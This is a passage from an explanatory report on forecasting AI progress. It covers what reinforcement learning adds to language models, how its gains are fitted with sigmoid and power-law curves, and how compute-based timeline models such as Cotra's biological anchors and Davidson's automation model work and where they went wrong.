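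None of the 15 blocked models set off a false alarm. Howe then designed a language in which linking tokens to their predecessors was useful for other reasons, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. Requiring both the component's signal and an early improvement in copying eliminated these false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning. Across the whole study, suitably designed rules gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

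Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay of 975 steps, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportion. The alarm usually came about 84% of the way to emergence. This version predicted all five runs in a final test with a new learning rate.

These models were small enough to train on one gaming graphics card. The early component also appeared before induction in public models with up to about a billion parameters, but there are too few comparable runs of those models to test the timing. To apply the method to a leading model, researchers would need to know what forms inside it before each ability of interest, and they know this for very few abilities. They would also need blocked training runs to measure false alarms, and developers have no such runs at that scale. Even then, the warning would come after the developer had paid for most of the training needed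 to reach the ability.

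## What does reinforcement learning add to a language model, and can the gain be predicted?

After pretraining, a model can often solve a hard problem on some attempts but not others. RL makes the successful kinds of attempt more common. Developers use it most on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding problems with tests. Nearly all the research on predicting the gains from RL also uses such problems.

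### One training step

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or 8,192 answers in all. The training program then compared each answer's reward with the group's average, as described earlier. It used GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

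Score of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. If 2 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each right answer scores about +2.6 and each wrong one −0.4. If 14 are right, each wrong answer scores about −2.6 and each right one only +0.4, so a right answer changes the model much more when right answers are rare.

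Group size matters most on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 15% of the time, and a group of 512 does more than 99% of the time. But with a fixed budget of answers, bigger groups leave room for fewer training steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. On the paper's easier problems, groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512.

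### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 but published little about its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had applied RL to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. During RL training the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score was 86.7%. The reward did not depend on length, but the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check and revise its work.

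The run used 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025, cites a higher estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that DeepSeek released alongside the one from this run: about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining compute. That estimate was probably several times too high, because 100,000 GPU-hours is only about 10^23 FLOP at the rate Epoch AI uses to convert GPU-hours for a similar chip.

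A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much RL it received. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well although its RL stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. Microsoft had first trained it to imitate reasoning written by one of OpenAI's models, so it benefited indirectly from OpenAI's RL.

### Longer reasoning as a source of gains

A model does another round of computation for each token it writes, using everything it has written so far as input. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. RL teaches models to use the extra tokens this way, which links RL to test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering.

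In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separated two effects of RL in one early reasoning model, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. RL improved the model's score somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning. It also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved the score much more. In OpenAI's chart for o1, longer reasoning with 100 times the test-time compute raised the score on AIME from about 20% to about 80%. Developers pay for training once, but longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

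The cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calculates that this made the result about three times cheaper in eight months, after accounting for the newer model's higher price per token. It very roughly estimates that, in general, reaching a given score becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind part of that trend.

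Forecasters therefore need to know how many tokens a reasoning model was allowed in order to interpret its score. The limit also matters during training. When Khatri and colleagues raised it from about 14,000 tokens per answer to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but was on course to level off at a higher performance.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. One way to investigate is to let the model try each problem many times. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

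1 − (1 − p)^N

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the original model could already produce.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time, for an average pass rate of 25.5%. After RL, it solves the first 99% of the time and the second never, so the average almost doubles to 49.5%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

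Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied the same year with ProRL, a much longer training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported that it found kinds of solution the original model did not. On this view, Yue and colleagues studied models that had not been trained for long enough.

Later work found both patterns. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL most often raised success on one attempt and lowered it over 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark. So a result from one model and one set of problems is weak evidence about RL in general.

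They also compared how the model solved 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits Yue's account. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

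Lucky guesses further complicate the comparison between original and trained models. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that the comparison can change when graders also check the reasoning.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied RL in chess, where a position has few enough legal moves that they could estimate the probability the model gave each one. They pretrained small language models on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then applied RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move with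 a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

The evidence suggests that RL usually builds on behaviour that the pretrained model already produces, if only very rarely. For forecasting, though, a very rare success can be equivalent to none. If RL raises a model's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in two, users will see a new ability that an ordinary test of the pretrained model would not have detected.

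### ScaleRL and the sigmoid forecast

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out how to predict the results of a long RL run from its early stages. They tested design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours, and combined the best ones into a recipe they call ScaleRL. Their forecasts use the sigmoid introduced earlier, whose parameters are the starting pass rate, ceiling, midpoint and steepness B.

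For the main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued the run to 100,000. The later results fell close to the curve. They repeated the test on a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, fitting the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checking it up to 45,000. The later results were again close to it.

These predictions are good, but only over a short distance. The runs went two to three times beyond the fitted data, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The example below shows why early data can't support a much longer forecast. Two runs both start at a pass rate of 0.30 with B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 13,333.

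| GPU-hours | Pass rate, ceiling 0.60 | Pass rate, ceiling 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.471 |
| 50,000 | 0.550 | 0.616 |
| 100,000 | 0.573 | 0.653 |

At 2,000 GPU-hours, the two runs' pass rates differ by 0.002. Khatri and colleagues graded 16,000 attempts for each measurement, but chance can still easily shift a pass rate by 0.004. A forecaster who stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours could not tell which run would end up 8 points ahead. By 10,000 GPU-hours, the gap is large enough to measure.

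Even complete runs leave some uncertainty about the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times and settled on an error margin of ±0.02. That margin accounts for random variation between runs but not for the possibility that the sigmoid is the wrong formula at much higher compute.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also used the fitted curves to compare design choices, because a change that helps early in a run can hurt later. Small batches of problems, for example, looked better at low compute and fell behind at high compute. The main results were:

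| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different training objective (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Larger batches | Raised the ceiling, with slower early progress |
| Longer answers | Raised the ceiling, with slower early progress |
| A larger model | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
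| Sending updates to the answering chips without a pause | Mostly increased speed |
| A different way of scaling rewards | Made little difference |

Arithmetic precision matters because the chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model run slightly different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training formula uses the ratio of those probabilities, and small mismatches distort it. The training objective matters for a related reason. DAPO stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it.

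These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid ScaleRL's choices one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO lowered the steepness B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. Lower precision also did little harm to the 8-billion-parameter model under the full recipe, but it hurt Llama 4 Scout. A ceiling therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, data and method, and a forecaster who treats it as the limit of RL will be wrong once a better recipe raises it.

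All of these curves predict the pass rate on problems held out from the training set. AIME scores rose with this pass rate in the main run. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate kept improving.

### Power laws and straight lines

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, described RL gains with a power law instead. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. For each model, the share of wrong answers fell as a power of compute:

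Share wrong ∝ C^(−k)

The exponent k was larger for larger models but levelled off:

k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, K is the highest exponent that a model of any size could reach, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of K. Tan and colleagues fitted these constants to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used them to predict the exponent of the 72-billion-parameter model. The prediction was close to the actual value. The formulas also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

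That is more ambitious than extending a single run, because it predicts how a model will learn before it has had any RL training. But the exponent gives only the rate of improvement, and a forecaster also needs the model's starting level. The power law and the sigmoid can both fit the same stretch of training well but give different long-run forecasts. The power law has no ceiling below 100%, so errors would shrink towards zero with enough compute, while the ScaleRL curve in one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons levels off at 0.61.

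A third option is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In October 2026 Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared this log-linear law with the sigmoid. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200 the two laws were almost indistinguishable.

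After that, the run on mathematics problems alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems levelled off, so the sigmoid predicted it better and the straight line was increasingly too high. Both runs started from the same model and shared 48,000 training problems, yet a different law predicted each one better, and nothing in the first 200 steps indicated which law that would be. Predictions for mathematics benchmarks and for the average of all benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

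Cheng, Huang and colleagues also suggest why both laws fit. In a simplified model, RL shifts probability from strategies that fail to strategies that work. Over a limited range, a sigmoid and a straight line both approximate the resulting curve closely, with errors that grow as the square of the range. If they are right, a close fit is weak evidence for either law, and a forecaster should expect both to fail when extended far enough.

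### Predicting RL gains from pretraining loss

All these forecasts need measurements from an RL run that has already started or from runs on similar models. Shen and colleagues tried to predict the result from pretraining. They combined chess models of four sizes, at various stages of pretraining, with different amounts of RL. The success rate on puzzles of medium difficulty followed

Success rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

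C is the compute spent on RL, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, f is the success rate at C₀, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and the rank correlation between the two strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as C₀ grew from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP. The gain g was also larger for models that had been pretrained on more tokens.

The formula also suggests how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% of small compute budgets to 32% of large ones. These shares apply to success on one attempt. RL barely improved success over 16 attempts in the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

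Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 versions of a language model, saved at different points in pretraining. The model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on mathematical text. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes the same tendency in a commercial coding model from the company Cursor, where a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. These findings partly answer the objection that pretraining loss has little to do with what a finished model can do. But the models within each experiment were trained on the same data, and finding f and g still takes several RL runs. Nobody has shown that pretraining loss can predict which of two companies' models, trained on different data, will score higher after RL.

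### How little RL teaches per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord argues that RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. Late in pretraining, each token still gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most 1 bit, and less if the result was easy to guess. On tasks that take a million tokens, the information per token is another hundred times smaller.

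Reinforcement learning can improve a model with very little information. In the 200 steps that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used for their fits, the model wrote about 1.6 million answers, so the rewards contained at most 1.6 million bits. Pretraining would supply that much from about 550,000 tokens, the length of a few novels. Yet those 200 steps clearly improved the model's mathematics. Ord's argument limits how much information a model can get from RL, but not how useful that information is. He acknowledges that a bit about whether a solution worked can be far more useful than a bit about the wording of an online comment, and that rewards for partial success could supply more information.

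Ord's best guess is that RL improves the skills developers train, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere than pretraining brought. Experiments partly support him. In Tan and colleagues' work, RL on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but brought only marginal gains in code and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw gains on some unrelated tasks and losses on others, and Qwen and Google's Gemma often moved in opposite directions when trained on the same problems. Narrow transfer doesn't by itself prevent broad ability, because developers can train on many more kinds of task, but it does mean they have to train for breadth deliberately.

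### How much further RL can scale

Epoch AI argued separately in 2025 that progress in reasoning might slow because RL compute could not keep growing at its recent rate. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 about four months after the full version of o1. RL compute could grow that fast only because it began as a small part of total training compute. The largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP. RL compute that started at the estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and grew tenfold every four months would reach 10^26 in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

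Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's charts. With 100 times the RL compute, o1's score on AIME rose from about 33% to 66%, half the slope that test-time compute gave. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the RL compute. That estimate is sensitive to his assumption that 100 times the training compute is worth 1,000 times the test-time compute. Jones's Hex experiments, which Ord cites in support, imply a figure closer to 225, which would reduce the estimate from a million to about 50,000.

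The compute needed for further scaling is easier to calculate. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company's RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that the model had 20 times more RL than its predecessor, on the same pretrained model, and used more compute after pretraining than during it. Both cases fit Epoch AI's timing, although exceeding the pretraining compute of one's own model is easier than matching the largest training run in the industry.

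Whether gains must slow as a result depends on the slope, which can change. Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that he had read the slope from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. It also noted that ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as the older GRPO recipe, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. Doubling Ord's slope would cut his 10,000-fold increase in compute to 100-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the cost. In April 2026 Meta reported that its Muse Spark model's success rate on training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, both on one attempt and over 16. This is evidence of steady returns only on problems the model had practised.

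The supply of suitable tasks may limit RL before compute does. Tan and colleagues found that a model could practise on the same problems 25 times with no clear harm, but at 100 times it began to overfit. Some tasks are also hard to practise. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that this is partly why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same software project, but a real shop would block a thousand copies from going through its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites to practise on, but this takes a lot of labour, which a forecast based only on RL compute leaves out.

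Outsiders also can't test these arguments just by watching whether new models keep improving, because companies change several things at once. For example, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3. Its newer models therefore combine stronger pretraining with whatever RL has added.

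## How do forecasts based on computing power work?

To put a date on an ability, a forecaster estimates the effective compute it would need (compute adjusted for better methods), projects how fast the available amount will grow, and works out when there will be enough. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, the wait is

Years = log(required ÷ available now) / log(g × a)

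Suppose an ability needs a million times today's effective compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the wait is 5.6 years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, the wait is 4.3 years.

The formula assumes constant growth, which may not be possible for that long. In the 5.6-year case, compute has to grow about 2,200-fold, so a developer who starts at 10^26 FLOP ends at about 2 × 10^29. *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025) estimates that energy supply could become a serious obstacle at around 10^29. In the 4.3-year case, better methods account for more of the progress, so the developer needs only about 4 × 10^28 FLOP.

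### OpenAI's compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

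A 3.4-month doubling time means nearly 12-fold growth a year, and the price of compute falls much more slowly. If it halves every 2.5 years, a developer who keeps up with the trend has to spend almost nine times as much each year as the year before. A hypothetical $10 million run would be followed five years later by one costing about $500 billion. Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of OpenAI's analysis, that the trend would soon become unaffordable.

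Growth in training compute did slow down. Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate was too high and that the trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published it. From 2012 to 2022, training compute doubled about every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold a year. Over five years, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would multiply compute by about 200,000, while a 5.7-month doubling time would multiply it by about 1,500.

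### The biological anchors

OpenAI's trend gave a growth rate for computing power but not the amount that human-level AI would need. Forecasters had long used the human brain to estimate that amount, asking when computers would match the computation it does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999.

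Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked a different question in a draft report in 2020: when could a developer afford to *train* a transformative model? She meant a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she made six estimates for the methods of 2020, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary lists them:

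| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but up to 12 days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
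| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but up to 32 years at a time | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The horizon anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra assumed a network that does about as much computation as a brain while processing what a person takes in during one second, which for reading is three or four words. She called this a subjective second. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many data points a network of that size would need:

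Compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × data points

The middle factor is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This might be about a second for a model predicting the next word, and months for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the report, with a range from one second to a billion seconds.

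The other anchors also involved a lot of judgement. The raw lifetime figure was about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra raised it partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would already have been enough. For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each doing as much computation as a nematode worm.

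Cotra expected training compute to grow rapidly up to 2025. After that, she assumed spending on the largest training run would double every two years, the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, and efficiency would double every two to three years. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. She capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumed the price of compute would level off after falling a millionfold.

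A simplified calculation roughly reproduces Cotra's date. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's distribution is near 3 × 10^34, 100 billion times more. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that increase takes 28 years, giving 2048. The full model gave a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, with about an 8% chance before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100. In August 2022 she moved her personal median to about 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at about 15%.

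### The Direct Approach: a requirement from pretraining loss

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the computing power required without relying on comparisons with the brain. Their Direct Approach uses pretraining loss to estimate how well a model has to predict text before a judge can't distinguish its writing from a person's. They argue that a model whose scientific papers were indistinguishable from real ones could do the intellectual work of writing them.

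The calculation uses the part of the loss above the floor. This is how much evidence, on average, each token would give an ideal judge, who knew all the true probabilities, about whether a person or the model wrote the text. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor in natural logarithms. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs 2.3 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 10), which takes about nine tokens. For a model 0.01 above the floor, the judge would need 230 tokens.

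People are worse judges, so the method includes a "human slowdown factor". With an illustrative factor of 50, a person would need about 11,500 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. Hoffmann's constants imply that reaching a loss 0.01 above the floor takes about 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP. The re-fitted Chinchilla constants imply about 3 × 10^30, or 500 times less. If compute grows 12-fold a year, that difference equals two and a half years of growth.

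According to *Now This Is Forecasting*, Epoch AI's own forecast also moved earlier when Epoch corrected the Chinchilla formula, and was sensitive to the slowdown factor and the standard for indistinguishable text. The method extends the scaling law far beyond the data behind it, by a factor of millions or billions in this example. The estimated computing requirement could be too high, because a model can do useful work even if readers can tell that a machine wrote the text, or too low, because a paper leaves out most of the failed attempts and practical work that went into it.

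### Davidson's gradual automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also written for Open Philanthropy, uses Cotra's method of estimating the final requirement but replaces her single threshold with a gradual process. As effective compute rises in the model, AI can do a growing share of human tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's central estimate was that AI needs 100 times more effective compute to go from doing 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000 times more to go from 20% to 100%.

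At 2.5-fold growth a year, the 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it takes about three years in Davidson's model, mainly because useful AI attracts more investment and speeds up AI research. In the central scenario, AI could do all economic tasks by around 2040, about a decade before Cotra's original median for a transformative model.

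### Which inputs were wrong?

By 2025 forecasters could compare these assumptions with several years of data. In February 2026 the writer Scott Alexander reviewed how they had held up in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Their biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI's estimate was 200%, or threefold growth. Combined with 3.6-fold growth in compute, that rate gives 10.7-fold growth in effective compute a year.

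In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, replacing 2.5-fold growth with 10.7-fold growth moves the date from 2048 to 2031 without changing any anchor. The error in algorithmic progress explains only part of that shift. If efficiency contributed a factor of 1.3 to Davidson's 2.5-fold growth, compute contributed a factor of about 1.9, roughly half of what Epoch AI measured.

Cotra had warned readers that this input was weak: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was an OpenAI study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet. That amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months, or improving about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate further, to 1.3-fold a year, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment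 accounts for just under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and the AlexNet figure accounts for the rest.

In a follow-up post, Alexander argues that Cotra had little choice, because no other study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. But OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which describes the AlexNet work, also reports faster rates for other tasks, though over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, a new design beat one from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, a gain of nearly fourfold a year. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute. A forecaster in 2020 therefore had some reason to use a wider range that included threefold growth.

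*Takeoff Speeds Update* put newer numbers into Davidson's model. Raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Also lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP at 2022 efficiency brought the date to late 2028. Its final estimate, which allows for slower growth in compute and efficiency, is about 2030.

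The evidence for the lower requirement is much weaker than the evidence for faster growth. The update assumes that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then uses Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute the rest would take. It says this percentage is hard to ground in data and treats anything from 1% to 10% as plausible. In its aggressive scenario, which assumes 10%, a smaller gap to full automation and no slowdown, AI can do every task by the end of 2026, but no such system exists as of early December 2026.

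### Measuring algorithmic progress

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute needed to reach it with each year's methods, as OpenAI did for AlexNet. The result depends on the task. AlexNet's performance was an easy target with few large reductions in compute left to find, and Alexander cites later research in which measured rates of progress differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

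*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) instead estimated the rate statistically from many published models, and found that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or grew about 2.7-fold a year. But as with chess programs, newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it's hard to separate their effects.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate them in December 2025 by comparing models of different sizes built with the same methods and data. They used their single scale of ability, on which

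Ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a gain of about 20-fold. A lower k means compute adds less ability, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Each family has only four models, and the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year. Across that range, the millionfold increase in the example would take from 2.6 to 10 years if compute grew fourfold a year. The central estimate also rose from sixfold to ninefold a year when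 the researchers tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable ones.

Even at a given time, the gain may depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed earlier, found that some improvements save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Suppose that the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^−0.05 under an old method and as C^−0.06 under a new one (invented exponents), and that the two methods are equally good at some small scale. With 10,000 times the compute of that small scale, the new method matches an old run that used about 6 times as much compute as the new one. With 100 million times, it matches an old run that used about 40 times as much.

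Ho and colleagues assume the saving is the same at every scale because they did not have the data to test this. If the saving varies with scale, the formula at the start of this section does not hold.

### The requirement for an ability nobody has built

The weakest step in these forecasts is estimating the compute needed for an ability that no system has yet. Forecasters can correct growth rates as data comes in, but they can't measure this requirement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that Cotra's model assumes a link between brain-like amounts of compute and general ability without demonstrating one. It adds that nobody has systematically and independently replicated either Cotra's or Davidson's model.

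*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that combining several anchors hides this problem. An estimate made from five quantities, each off by about a factor of two, will typically be off by only a factor of four or five, because some of the errors cancel. Cancellation doesn't help if one of the quantities has no connection to the answer. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which the essay takes as a sign that something was wrong with how Cotra chose her anchors. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast date. That makes the nematodes less important, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right.

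The essay also calls Cotra's compute requirement badly wrong, but this is harder to establish. According to Kaplan, most Claude models in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency has grown threefold a year since 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, or about 5 × 10^30 if efficiency has grown sixfold a year. Both figures are above the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight, and below the median of the short-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrived at about this scale, her main anchors would turn out too high, but that hasn't happened yet.

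Test-time compute is a more immediate difficulty. The essay cites an estimate that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only a little over twice as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the last. Part of GPT-5's improvement came from longer reasoning, which a forecast based on training compute alone leaves out.

Defenders of the anchors reply that a wide distribution is better than none. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits on the date. For a planner in 2020 who had assumed that transformative AI was centuries away, a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052 were a reason to start preparing. But the distribution for the requirement covers more than 20 powers of ten, and *A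 comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* expresses doubt that the report's arguments should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much.

Both points can be true, because the forecast was more useful as a warning than as a schedule, though its headline median encouraged people to read it as a schedule. In the discussion under the 2026 essay, a market analyst describes a similar problem from 2015, when reasonable assumptions about future demand for carbon fibre in cars gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of 1,000. The analyst explained why no single estimate would be useful, then set out the possible paths and how to respond to each.

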